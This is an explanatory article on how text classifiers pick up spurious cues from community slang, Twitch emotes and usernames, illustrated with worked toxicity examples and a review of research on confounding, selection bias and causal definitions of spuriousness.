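# Spurious lexical cues in text classifiers: why community slang can look predictive without a causal explanation

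## How does a classifier read the language of an online community?

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels: spam or not spam, toxic or not toxic, positive, neutral or negative. Social-media companies use classifiers to moderate comments, and researchers use them to count opinions across millions of posts. Most classifiers learn from examples, and much of what they learn is lexical cues, which are words or word-like units that change the prediction when present. Some cues are related to the label's meaning, as insults are to toxicity. Others predict the label only because of where the examples came from, and researchers call these spurious cues. If most of the toxic examples in a collection come from one gaming chat, for instance, a greeting popular in that chat will also predict "toxic". Community slang, the words, spellings and in-jokes used mostly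 within one online group, can provide many such cues.

### From labelled messages to a weighted sum

A programmer could write a classifier's rules by hand, such as marking a review as positive if it contains "love" without "don't" before it. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) warn that such rules are fragile as situations and data change. The usual alternative is supervised learning, in which people label a collection of texts, called the training set, and an algorithm looks for a way to reproduce those labels from the text. For a toxicity classifier, the algorithm receives messages labeled 1 or 0, but no definition of toxicity.

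Software first splits each message into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, usernames or emote codes. Emotes are small pictures in the chat of Twitch, a live-streaming platform, and viewers produce them by typing code words such as "Kappa" or "PogChamp". The simplest representation of a text, the bag of words, records how often each token occurs and discards the order. A collection of texts then becomes a table with one row per text and one column per distinct token. According to *Feature extraction*, a manual page for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, 10,000 short texts such as emails produce a table with around 100,000 columns, and more than 99% of the cells in such tables are typically zero.

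The way software splits chat messages into words affects which parts of them a classifier can use. By default, scikit-learn's tool converts text to lower case and keeps only strings of two or more letters, digits or underscores. It changes "Kappa" to "kappa", drops the emoticon ":(", and turns "@maria_77" into "maria_77", which gets a column like any other word. A word that never occurred in the training set has no column, so the software ignores it in later messages.

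Logistic regression, the classic method for two labels, attaches a number to each column, the feature weight. To judge a message, the classifier multiplies each token's count $x_i$ by its weight $w_i$, adds up the results, adds a constant $b$ called the bias, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b, \qquad P(\text{toxic}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a toxicity classifier has already learned its weights and labels a message toxic when its score is above 0.5. A streamer called zork has an emote that viewers type as "zorkHype". Someone writes "gg uninstall pls zorkHype", a sarcastic "good game" followed by advice to give up playing. The streamer and the weights are invented.

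| Token | Feature weight | Score so far |
|---|---|---|
| (bias) | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| gg | −0.7 | −2.3 |
| uninstall | +1.3 | −1.0 |
| pls | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| zorkHype | +1.6 | +0.7 |

A score of 0.7 gives a probability of 0.67, and the classifier flags the message. Without the emote, the score is −0.9, the probability is 0.29, and the same taunt passes. Because the score $z$ is the logarithm of the odds, the emote's weight of 1.6 multiplies the odds of "toxic" by $e^{1.6}$, about five, whatever else the message contains. The classifier adds the weights of "uninstall" and "zorkHype" in the same way, although "uninstall" carries the insult and "zorkHype" mostly shows whose stream the writer watches. If a viewer of another stream sends the taunt with that stream's own emote, which was not in the training set, the emote adds nothing and the probability is again 0.29.

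Jurafsky and Martin describe neural networks, which are more complex, as stacked logistic regressions. Current networks account for word order and split unfamiliar words into pieces instead of dropping them. But they still learn from labelled examples, so they can use an emote that correlates with the label, just as the weighted sum can.

### What a test score covers

Developers normally hold back part of the labelled texts, train on the rest, and report accuracy on the held-back part. Dolin, d'Hauthuille and Vattani (2021), in *FeelsGoodMan*, did this with 1,880 Twitch messages labelled positive, neutral or negative, training on 1,502 and testing on 378. Their best classifier, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), got 71.2% right, and logistic regression got 69.6%.

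This is an in-distribution test because both parts share one training context, meaning the same channels, authors, dates and collection rules. ("Channel" here means any bounded place of conversation, such as a Twitch chat, a subreddit or a Telegram group.) It cannot expose a classifier that relies on zorkHype, because the emote goes with the label in the held-back messages just as it did in training. An out-of-distribution test takes its texts from a different context. Dolin and colleagues ran one when they trained classifiers on tweets, Yelp reviews and film reviews and applied them to the 378 Twitch messages. Accuracy was 44%, 42% and 37%. About 41% of the messages were positive, so a program that always answered "positive" would have done roughly as well.

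Much of the missing knowledge concerned emotes. Dolin and colleagues estimated each emote's sentiment from the ordinary words that Twitch users use in similar contexts. They then gave a second classifier the tweet-trained model's prediction and a few summary figures on the emotes in the message, such as their average sentiment. Accuracy rose from 44% to 69%. Some of that gain may have come from training the second classifier on labelled Twitch messages, but the emote figures accounted for 93% of its feature importance, a measure of how much each input contributes to the decisions of the classifier's trees.

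Those results are from 2021 and come from small models. *Among Us* (2025) found a related problem without any slang. It used psycholinguistic features of Reddit users' writing in mainstream subreddits to distinguish those who engage with conspiracy communities from those who do not. A single model for all the subreddits did up to 17 percentage points worse than models that each covered one subreddit.

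### How much vocabulary belongs to one community

The fullest measurement of community language comes from Lucy and Bamman (2021), in *Characterizing English Variation across Social Media Communities with BERT*. They took Reddit comments from May and June 2019, kept 474 of the 500 busiest subreddits after removing those with too little English, and sampled 80,000 comments from each, over 1.4 billion tokens in all. For every reasonably frequent word they asked how much more common it was in one subreddit than across the whole set:

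$$\text{PMI}(t,s) = \log \frac{P(t \mid s)}{P(t)}$$

Here $P(t \mid s)$ is word $t$'s share of the word use in subreddit $s$, and $P(t)$ is its share overall. This is pointwise mutual information, with the subreddit in place of a classifier's label. A word equally common everywhere scores zero. Lucy and Bamman counted users rather than occurrences, so a person who repeats a word a thousand times counts once. They also divided by $-\log P(t,s)$, which keeps the score between −1 and 1 and reduces the inflated values that rare words otherwise get.

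The highest-scoring words in r/justnomil, a forum about difficult mothers-in-law, include "fdh" (future damn husband), which 354 people used, and "jnmom" (an annoying mother). In r/gardening, they include "clematis" and "milkweed", which are plant names rather than slang. A word scores high if it is distinctive of the community, whether it is slang or an ordinary term for the community's subject.

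Word counts can't detect when a community gives an existing word a different meaning. For example, "python" is a programming language in r/cscareerquestions and a spacecraft in r/elitedangerous. To find such meanings, Lucy and Bamman used BERT, a language model that represents each occurrence of a word as a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on the surrounding sentence. For each of 13,240 common tokens, they grouped 500 sampled occurrences into clusters, treated each cluster as a sense, and matched every other occurrence to its nearest cluster. They then applied the same normalised score to senses to find which ones are characteristic of each subreddit. In r/libertarian, "nap" stands for the non-aggression principle. The word scores 0.185, well below the 0.30 cutoff for the top 2% of scores, but this sense of it scores 0.351, almost double the corresponding cutoff of 0.18.

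Lucy and Bamman checked the scores against glossaries that members of 57 subreddits had written for newcomers. The median score on the word measure was 0.179 for glossary words and 0.013 for other words; on the sense measure, the medians were 0.130 and 0.021. Of the glossary words that occurred often enough to receive a score, 22% were in the top 2% by word and 31% by sense. That is good agreement given how inconsistent glossaries are (some list "lol"), but most of the terms members thought worth explaining still fall below the cutoff.

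Vocabulary also varies with who is writing. Lucy and Bamman found more community-specific language in subreddits whose users comment often and stay loyal to one subreddit, and less in the largest communities. In 90% of subreddits, users who made at least half their comments in that subreddit were more likely than others to use its distinctive words. A classifier that relies on such a word may be detecting committed members as much as the community.

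Later work has made slang easier to find in bulk. In *From Utterances to Networks*, Wang, Underwood and Sun (2026) used 54 of the same glossaries to test whether small language models could tell when a term in a Reddit comment carried its glossary meaning. The best model reached an F1 of 93% when given the term and its definition, and 84% when given the subreddit's full glossary to search. F1 combines the share of flagged uses that were right with the share of true uses found. The model then identified 3,965 slang terms in use. Wang and colleagues also observed that when a game gained a new mode, use of the matching term rose sharply and then levelled off, so slang can indicate when a text was written as well as where it came from.

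Communities of AI agents also develop their own vocabularies. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied 42 forums on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where only AI agents post. They measured differences in word use between forums with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two forums use every word at the same rate. The average divergence grew from 0.39 in week 5 to 0.52 in week 22. Long-standing agents hardly changed how they wrote. Newcomers tended to arrive with language that already fitted the forum, and those that fitted stayed active longer. A distinctive vocabulary can therefore come from who joins and who stays, without members changing how they write.

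In *Community-Specific Slang and Entity Detection via Semantic Shift in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (June 2026), Kruk, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a way to find a community's own terms without a glossary or a comparison across hundreds of forums. They start with DistilRoBERTa, a small general-purpose language model, and record its vector for each word. They then fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training, on posts from one subreddit and record the vectors again. They measure how far each word has moved by the cosine similarity between its old and new vectors, which is 1 when the two point the same way. The 10% of words with the lowest similarity are the candidates for slang, names and lore. They tried this on r/Technology, r/Gaming and r/WorldofWarcraft.

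The evidence for this idea is thin. Any vocabulary has a bottom tenth, even that of a forum with no slang. The main numerical support is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which fell from 1,183 to 19 on the World of Warcraft posts. This drop shows that the model adapted to the forum, but not that the words that moved most are the forum's slang. In a separate test, Kruk and colleagues blanked out slang words in example sentences and had the models guess them. F1 was close to zero with or without fine-tuning, although some wrong guesses were near misses ("kill" for "gank"). The case for the candidate lists themselves rests on their looking plausible to a reader.

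### Emotes as vocabulary

Twitch is the extreme case. Dolin and colleagues collected 8.06 million emotes from Twitch and two add-on services, and found more than 400,000 of them in 313 million messages from one week of June 2021. Emotes made up a third of all distinct tokens but only 5.5% of token occurrences. The 100 most popular emotes accounted for 35.1% of emote use and the top 1,000 for 52.1%, leaving nearly half to hundreds of thousands of others. Few of these rarer emotes will appear often enough in any one training set for a classifier to learn much about them.

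Emotes make up a far larger share of the words in big, busy chats. Ból, Drożdż and colleagues (2026), in *Some Twitch chats exhibit multifractal characteristics resembling stream-of-consciousness narrative*, analysed nine chats of three top streamers from late 2025. Emotes were 12 to 31% of the words, and 19 to 44% of messages contained only emotes. Messages averaged between 2.1 and 2.6 words. When a classifier adds up the weights of so few tokens, a single large weight will often determine the label.

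Most of these codes mean little to outsiders. Ansari, Martin and Mashhadi (2026), in *ToxiTwitch*, found that over 80% of the emotes in comments from two popular channels, HasanAbi (politics and talk) and LolTyler1 (gaming), were specific to the channel, usually available only to paying subscribers. They asked Llama-3-8B, a small language model from 2024, to explain emotes. It described 93 of 100 site-wide emotes correctly, but could describe only 72 of LolTyler1's 318 and 145 of HasanAbi's 736. Larger and newer models may be able to describe more of them. A classifier that starts with no information about an emote's meaning can rely only on the labels in its training set.

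### How usernames get into the text

A dataset may store the author's name in a separate field and still be full of usernames, because people and software write them into the messages. The common routes are these:

- Users mention each other. "@maria_77 nice shot" puts Maria's name into somebody else's message, and the names that recur most are those of the streamer, the moderators and the regulars.
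- Replies quote what they answer. Email programs and older forum software copy the earlier post under a line such as "maria_77 wrote:", which brings in her name and her vocabulary too.
- Signatures repeat a name, a job title or a favourite saying at the foot of every post by the same person.
- Retweets in many Twitter datasets begin with "RT @maria_77:", so one popular account can appear at the head of thousands of texts.
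- Bots greet, warn and thank people by name in fixed wording.

Bots are easy to overlook because they post only a small share of a chat's messages. In four of their nine chats, Ból and colleagues noticed series of messages exactly 23 or 25 words long. Almost all of these apparently came from bots, most often triggered by a subscription payment. They typically made up no more than 0.5% of a session, but 0.5% of the largest chat, which had 346,878 messages, would be about 1,700 near-copies of one template.

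Lucy and Bamman guarded against both problems. They replaced every username with one placeholder token, and when sampling comments to learn word senses, they skipped any in which the five tokens on either side of the word recurred ten or more times. The placeholder hides who was mentioned but still shows that someone was, so frequent mentions remain visible in a channel where people constantly address one another. Replacing usernames also misses nicknames such as "Nickel", which viewers of the reality show *90 Day Fiancé* use for a cast member named Nicole.

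## When is a predictive word spurious?

Imagine two channels with 10,000 messages each. In channel A, 40% of messages are toxic; in channel B, 5% are. A slang greeting appears in 20% of A's messages and 1% of B's, and in both channels people use it as often in toxic messages as in harmless ones. An analyst who pools the two channels gets these counts:

| | With the greeting | Of these, toxic | Without it | Of these, toxic |
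|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 2,000 | 800 (40%) | 8,000 | 3,200 (40%) |
| Channel B | 100 | 5 (5%) | 9,900 | 495 (5%) |
| Pooled | 2,100 | 805 (38.3%) | 17,900 | 3,695 (20.6%) |

Within each channel, messages with the greeting are as likely to be toxic as messages without it. In the pooled data, they are almost twice as likely to be toxic, because 2,000 of the 2,100 messages with the greeting come from A. A logistic regression that used only this token would learn a weight of about 0.87, which multiplies the odds of "toxic" by 2.4.

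Researchers describe such a situation with a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Here one arrow runs from the channel to the greeting, because A's members have adopted it. Another runs from the channel to insults, because A's members insult each other more, and a third runs from insults to the label "toxic". No arrow runs from the greeting to the label. The greeting and the label are correlated only because both depend on the channel, which is the confounder. Deleting the greeting from every message would not change the number of toxic messages.

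The link can also reverse. If the greeting catches on in B and goes out of fashion in A, the rates of 20% and 1% could swap. In that case, 6.7% of messages with the greeting are toxic, against 24.4% of those without it. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) give a medical parallel in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*. A classifier learns to detect a disease from the records of hospitals that differ both in how common the disease is and in their boilerplate text. The classifier relies on formatting markers, and its accuracy falls at hospitals outside the training set.

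### Confounders, selection and labels that leave traces

Confounding is only one source of spurious links between words and labels. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) also identify data selection as a source, and treat separately the case in which the label causes the text. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) likewise lists confounding, selection bias and reverse causation as distinct sources of non-causal association.

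As well as the channel, the date and the author can confound the link between slang and toxicity. A catchphrase may spread during the week of a tournament final, when tempers are also short, so the date affects both the word's use and the toxicity. Or one prolific troll may have a pet phrase, which makes the author the confounder.

The way messages are selected can create a link between a word and toxicity that doesn't exist in the community. Suppose that 10% of the messages in a chat are toxic, that 10% mention the moderator @maria_77, and that the two are independent. Of 10,000 messages, 1,000 mention her, and 100 of those are toxic. Another 900 toxic messages don't mention her. Viewers report every toxic message and nothing else. A researcher collects all reported messages plus all messages that mention the moderator, for a total of 1,900. In this collection, 10% of the messages that mention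 her are toxic, compared with 100% of the rest. A classifier trained on it will treat her name as strong evidence that a message is harmless, even though the name is unrelated to toxicity in the full chat.

An analyst can make the same mistake after the data are collected. Splitting the greeting data by channel removed a false link because the channel influences both the word and the label. But if mentions of the moderator and insults both attract the moderator's attention, splitting a chat's messages by whether a moderator looked at them could create a false link between the two. *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (2024) makes the general point that a third variable can correlate with two related variables without being a confounder, and that adjusting for the wrong variable adds bias.

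In the remaining case, the label itself produces the token. A forum moderator might sign every deletion with the note "removed by maria_77", and a researcher might download the posts with their notes and use deletion as the toxic label. The name then appears in every toxic post and almost no others. A classifier will score nearly perfectly on held-back posts, but the name won't help it classify new posts, which no one has moderated yet. The link is causal, but it runs from the label to the word, so erasing the note doesn't make the post less toxic. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) states the general principle that manipulating a cause may change its effect, but manipulating an effect doesn't change its cause.

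A word can still be a legitimate cue when the label produces it, however. Reviewers write "love" because they enjoyed a film, so here too the label produces the word. *CausalSent* (2025) reports that in a standard set of film reviews, the presence of "love" is associated with an 18.4% higher chance of positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier ought to use this cue because people express enjoyment with "love" almost everywhere they write, whereas the moderator's note depends on one forum's habits.

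Whether the text or the label comes first often depends on who supplies the label. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a writer's intent causes the text if writers state it themselves, but the text causes the label if other people read it and guess the intent. Toxicity labels usually come from readers, so Feder and colleagues treat the label in content moderation as an effect of the text. Jin and colleagues recommend recording the causal direction when collecting language data, and *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) repeats this advice.

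The direction matters because it changes what a good classifier should look like in the data. Veitch and colleagues call a classifier counterfactually invariant to a property, such as community style, if its prediction would stay the same had that property been different and everything else equal. They proved that such a classifier leaves a statistical trace:

- If the label causes the text, its predictions are independent of the property among texts with the same label.
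- If the text causes the label and only a confounder links the label to the property, its predictions are independent of the property overall.

The rule for text that causes the label fits the two channels badly. It would require a classifier to flag equal shares of the messages with and without the greeting, but 38.3% of messages with the greeting are toxic, compared with 20.6% of those without it, so even a classifier that made no mistakes would violate the rule. The proof assumes that the parts of the text unaffected by the property, here the insults, are statistically independent of it, which is not true in these channels. Veitch and colleagues call this assumption the main limitation of their work and say that in such cases their method discards more information than necessary.

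Their experiments show how badly a non-causal link can mislead a classifier. They trained BERT to predict whether Amazon shoppers had found a review helpful. In the training data, the helpfulness label matched the review's sentiment (helpful and positive, or unhelpful and negative) only 30% of the time. As they raised that share in the test data, accuracy fell steeply, and at 80% the classifier did worse than chance. Those experiments date from 2021, but a test from August 2026, described below, shows that models of this family still pick up such cues with ordinary training.

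### What researchers mean by "spurious"

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, but machine-learning researchers rarely use the word so strictly. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found that only 12 (4%) relied on a causal definition. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, found in 44% of papers, was that it fails to generalise to new data. Other reasons were that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), that it does harm (28%) or that a human wouldn't use it (18%). Some papers fell into more than one group.

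The greeting is spurious on almost any of these definitions. A harder case is a slang word that is sometimes an insult, such as "bot". In gaming chats, "you're a bot" means that someone plays as badly as a computer-controlled opponent, but "Is the bot down?" is a question about the chat's software. Between friends, "gg bot" may be affectionate.

"Bot" stops predicting toxicity if the classifier is moved to a technical-support channel, where the word almost always refers to software. But a correlation that weakens in a new setting is not necessarily spurious. Feder and colleagues point out that "boring" may count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance, and they don't call that correlation spurious, because the word bears directly on the label in both cases. The same applies to "bot", which is an insult in a smaller share of its uses in the technical-support channel but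 still bears directly on toxicity in those uses.

Relevance to the task is no easier to apply as a criterion. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) describes a search for misleading cues in 25,000 tweets that people had labeled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. The search excluded every word in a hate-speech lexicon, on the grounds that such words indicate toxicity and so can't be artifacts. The tokens it found included "@", "you", "white" and "trash", but "trash" is an insult in some sentences and not in others. Lexicon words aren't always a sign of hate, either. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021) cites a 2017 finding by Davidson and colleagues that annotators judged only a small percentage of the texts flagged by a lexicon to be hate speech.

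### The case that every single word is spurious

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, which removes the need to sort words one by one. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word usually accompanies praise, but a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by it alone, because it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature carries information about the label. With two labels, $P(\text{label} \mid \text{word}) = 0.5$ for every word, and only combinations of words are informative.

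Real datasets are not like this, and Gardner and colleagues account for the difference with a simple model of biased collection. The model starts with an unbiased pool in which a share $f$ of messages contain the word, and half of those are toxic. A collector draws a message at random. If it contains the word and is not toxic, the collector rejects it with probability $r$ and draws again. Otherwise, the collector keeps it. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the outcome resembles that of many human biases, not that people work this way. For instance, a person looking for harmless chat might tend to skip messages that contain "bot".

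On any draw, the collector keeps a toxic message with the word with probability $f/2$, and rejects a message and starts over with probability $fr/2$. The probability $P_b$ in the finished dataset therefore satisfies

$$P_b(\text{toxic}, \text{word}) = \frac{f}{2} + \frac{fr}{2}\,P_b(\text{toxic}, \text{word}) \quad\Rightarrow\quad P_b(\text{toxic}, \text{word}) = \frac{f}{2-fr}$$

For messages with the word and either label, the collector also keeps a share $1-r$ of the harmless ones:

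$$P_b(\text{word}) = \frac{f}{2} + \frac{f(1-r)}{2} + \frac{fr}{2}\,P_b(\text{word}) \quad\Rightarrow\quad P_b(\text{word}) = \frac{f(2-r)}{2-fr}$$

Dividing the first result by the second gives

$$P_b(\text{toxic} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

Among the messages with the word that the collector keeps, the toxic share is 0.5 if the collector rejects none of the harmless ones and 1 if the collector rejects all of them. If $r = 0.5$, the share is 2/3. For example, if 500 toxic and 500 harmless messages contain the word, the collector throws out 250 of the harmless ones, which leaves 500 toxic messages out of 750.

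The sample size doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more data in the same way makes the estimate more precise but cannot remove the bias. With 100 messages that contain the word, the observed toxic share will usually lie between 57% and 76%. With 10,000, it will usually lie between 65.7% and 67.6%, a narrower range still centred on the wrong value. Smaller biases also become detectable in larger datasets. A rejection rate of only 5% moves the share from 50% to 51.3%, and about 6,000 messages with the word are enough to distinguish that from chance at two standard errors. Gardner and colleagues based a statistical test for suspicious words on this reasoning. They suggest that using many annotators can help if the annotators have different biases that partly cancel out, though biases they all share will remain.

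The formula also shows that a word's toxic share reveals little about what produced that share. Suppose the analyst of the two channels randomly discards harmless messages until half of the data is toxic. About 68% of the remaining messages with the greeting will then be toxic. A collector who rejects 53% of counterexamples from a single, unbiased channel would produce the same figure. The pooled word counts are identical even though the first dataset has a confounder and the second has a biased collector.

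By this standard, "bot" is spurious, and so are "idiot" and "amazing". The standard is this broad because Gardner and colleagues are asking how to test whether a machine understands language. They say that exploiting "amazing" is useful if the goal is to classify film reviews accurately, and a moderator has a similar goal. For moderation, then, the argument shows that no single word should determine the classification, but it offers no way to tell the greeting from the insult.

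Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that the standard is both too weak and too strong. For example, a training set might contain four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Every word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the pairs, and if it learns that "very good" is positive, it will get "not very good" wrong. Removing that shortcut requires balancing pairs of words as well, then triples, and so on, but balancing every combination leaves the model nothing to learn.

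Schwartz and Stanovsky also defend fallback meanings, the interpretations people assume when the context doesn't settle the matter. Their argument is especially relevant to Twitch chat because messages are so short. If the whole message is "bot", a reader has to rely mostly on what the word usually means in that channel. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that such defaults will sometimes be wrong, and one alternative they propose is a model that abstains or asks when the context is insufficient.

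### Changing the word instead of counting it

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) replies to Gardner and colleagues with a miniature language in which each sentence names a food, continues with "was" or "wasn't", and ends with an adjective. Suppose the reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 75% of pizza sentences are positive and 75% of sushi sentences are negative. "Pizza" then predicts the label. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was greasy" leaves the sentiment negative. The label is correlated with the word but invariant to an intervention on it, meaning a change to that word alone.

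The opposite can happen too. Take four equally common sentences about a pizza:

- "It was delicious" and "it wasn't disappointing" are positive.
- "It was disappointing" and "it wasn't delicious" are negative.

The words "was", "wasn't", "delicious" and "disappointing" each appear equally often with both labels, so all four satisfy Gardner and colleagues' condition. But replacing "was" with "wasn't" always reverses the sentiment, so the label depends on a word that has no correlation with it.

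Eisenstein concludes that correlation is a poor guide to which words are spurious. Even in his toy language, no word correlates with the label only if several probabilities take exact values, and a larger grammar would add many more such constraints. Almost every word in real text will therefore correlate with the label to some degree. A correlation is a concern when changing the word would not change the label, and judging that requires understanding the task. For example, a film critic knows that an actor's name shouldn't affect the sentiment of a review, and a member of channel A knows that the greeting shouldn't affect the label.

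Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, proved that statistical independence cannot replace that knowledge. Suppose half of all messages are toxic, both with and without a certain word. The word may have no effect on any message, but the same figures would arise if adding it made every harmless message toxic and every toxic message harmless. A word is unlikely to do exactly that, but a weaker version is plausible for "bot", which can turn a remark to a stranger into an insult and a jab at a friend into an obvious joke. Similarly, in the opening example, a greeting with no effect would produce equal rates within each channel, but so could one whose effects cancel out. We conclude that the greeting has no effect because we know what it means.

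On Eisenstein's approach, "bot" is not spurious in "you're a bot", because replacing it with "legend" changes the label, but the same replacement in "is the bot down?" leaves the label unchanged. A classifier that gives the word a single feature weight has to average over both uses. Some of that weight may also come from a confounder. If the members of a rude channel often talk about their chat software, harmless questions about the bot will come mostly from a place where toxic messages are common, and the word will be a marker of the channel as well as a real cue.

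### Irrelevant words and necessary ones

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn this difference into two quantities. Applied to a word and the label "toxic", they are:

- **Probability of necessity:** among toxic messages that contain the word, the share that would stop being toxic if another word that fits took its place.
- **Probability of sufficiency:** among harmless messages without the word, the share that would become toxic if someone put it in.

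When the label is sentiment, a film title such as "Titanic" has necessity and sufficiency close to zero. Joshi and colleagues call such features irrelevant, and a model should ignore them. The word "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency, because removing it often reverses the meaning of a sentence, but its presence alone doesn't determine that meaning. Even an ideal reader has to use it together with the words around it.

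Suppose 600 of 1,000 messages containing "bot" are toxic. Replacing the word makes 450 of them harmless, while the other 150 stay toxic because they contain a second insult, so the word's probability of necessity is 0.75. Suppose also that adding "bot" to 1,000 harmless messages makes 100 of them toxic, which gives a probability of sufficiency of 0.10. For the greeting, both probabilities are zero. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its sufficiency, which gives 0.9 for "bot" and 1 for the greeting. They admit that this definition may be too strict, since context can change the effect of almost any word. The necessity score separates the two words far better. In practice, a classifier can lose the greeting without harm, but it needs "bot" and enough context to interpret it.

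Joshi and colleagues tested whether the difference matters in training. They used RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, on natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The irrelevant cue was an added "!!", and the necessary cue was a high overlap between the words of the two sentences. They balanced the training data so that neither cue predicted the label, then erased each cue from the model's internal representation. Erasing the punctuation had no significant effect on accuracy, while erasing the overlap caused a large drop.

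To calculate either probability, someone has to relabel the edited messages. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) automates much of a related check. One language model proposes suspicious patterns, and statistical tests keep those that reliably occur with a label. For each remaining pattern, a language model rewrites examples to remove it without changing their meaning, and a second model checks that the meaning is unchanged. If the classifier's prediction shifts, it was using the pattern. On natural language inference, BERT depended on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. On sentiment data, the method found no pattern that the classifier exploited, even among those that looked suspicious and correlated with a label, and correcting for those patterns did not help. Whether a word is spurious in the data and whether a particular classifier relies on it are therefore separate questions.

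All of these edits assume that someone can say what the correct label would be afterwards, and for toxicity this depends on who is reading. If annotators from outside a gaming community take every "bot" as an insult, replacing the word will change their label every time, so it will look like a genuine cause of toxicity even though members would reject many of those labels. *Sociocultural knowledge is needed for selection of shots in hate speech detection* (2023) reports a similar problem with the names of groups that hate speech targets. Models relied on these names and could flag innocuous text that contained them. The project compiled a lexicon of slurs and targeted groups for Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. Classifiers did better on German and Hindi tests when their training examples were chosen with the lexicon's help than when they were chosen at random. Community glossaries, like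 those that Wang and colleagues gave to small language models, could help select training examples for slang in the same way.

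## Why does training give such words so much weight?

Training a classifier searches for the weights that make the training labels most probable. For each message, the algorithm computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label, and it adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the total. In logistic regression, a toxic message raises the weights of all the tokens in it, and a harmless message lowers them. If "uninstall" and "zorkHype" each occur once in the same message, that message changes both weights by the same amount. A token therefore gains weight when it appears disproportionately in messages with one label, which can happen by chance or because of where the training data came from.

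### Words that lean one way by chance

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of toxic and harmless messages, and 50,000 of its tokens each occur in exactly five messages and have no real link to the label. The probability that all five messages are toxic is $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$, and the probability that all five are harmless is the same. So about 1 in 16 of these tokens, or roughly 3,125, will appear with only one label.

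Slang adds rare tokens because its spelling varies. *A Study of Slang Representation Methods* (Kolla, Ilievski and colleagues, 2022) lists "wazzzup", "wassup", "wasssssup", "wasup" and "sup" as versions of one greeting. A bag of words gives each version its own column, which turns one fairly common word into several rare ones.

Now take a token that occurs in $n$ toxic messages and no harmless ones, and assume that the rest of each message adds nothing to the score. The score is then the token's weight $w$, and the loss on these messages and its slope are

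$$L(w) = n\log(1+e^{-w}), \qquad \frac{dL}{dw} = -\frac{n}{1+e^{w}}$$

The slope is negative for every $w$, so a larger weight always gives a lower loss and no finite weight is best. A weight of 4.6 gives the five messages a toxic probability of 0.99, a weight of 6.9 gives 0.999, and a weight of 9.2 gives 0.9999. Each increase takes about ten times as many training steps as the one before, because the slope flattens as the weight grows.

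Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that if some weighted sum classifies every training message correctly, the weights of an unpenalised logistic regression grow without limit, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Text data often meet this condition. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) restates that such a sum always exists when the rows of the data table are linearly independent. This requires at least as many columns as texts, which is common with a bag of words. The weight of a chance token then depends largely on when the developer stops training.

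The usual safeguard is an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights by adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i^2$ to the loss. The best weight for the one-sided token now solves $n/(1+e^{w}) = \lambda w$, which has a finite solution. The table compares two such tokens with the greeting from the two-channel example, where the greeting is the model's only token.

| Penalty strength λ | 5 messages, all toxic | 500 messages, all toxic | Greeting: 2,100 messages, 805 toxic |
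|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | no limit | 0.871 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 4.67 | 0.869 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 2.82 | 0.851 |

The penalty mostly affects tokens with little evidence behind them. At a penalty strength of 10, the token that appears in five messages has almost no influence, while the greeting keeps 98% of its weight.

A minimum-count threshold is cruder. If the developer drops every token that occurs in fewer than ten messages, all 50,000 rare tokens disappear, and a token that occurs in exactly ten has a 1 in 512 chance of appearing under just one label. The threshold also removes rare insults and most emotes, but leaves the greeting in place.

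Neural networks can also pick up a cue from very few examples. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern of random pixels to a few training images of one class. One to three altered images in a training set of 50,000 or more were enough for networks to associate the pattern with that class. Accuracy on unaltered test images barely changed, so measuring ordinary test accuracy would not have revealed the problem. An L2 penalty and random noise added to the inputs both weakened the association.

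### Correlations that more data does not remove

The greeting gains weight in training because it helps predict toxicity when the classifier misses an insult. The insults that make messages toxic are in the text, so a classifier that recognised all of them would gain no information from the greeting. But insults come in many spellings, and some depend on context. Suppose the classifier recognises half of the toxic messages, whether or not they contain the greeting. Among the remaining messages, the odds of "toxic" have halved both with the greeting and without it, so their ratio is still 2.4 and the greeting's best weight is still 0.87. Recognising more insults reduces the number of messages for which the greeting matters, but it doesn't reduce the weight until the classifier misses hardly any insults.

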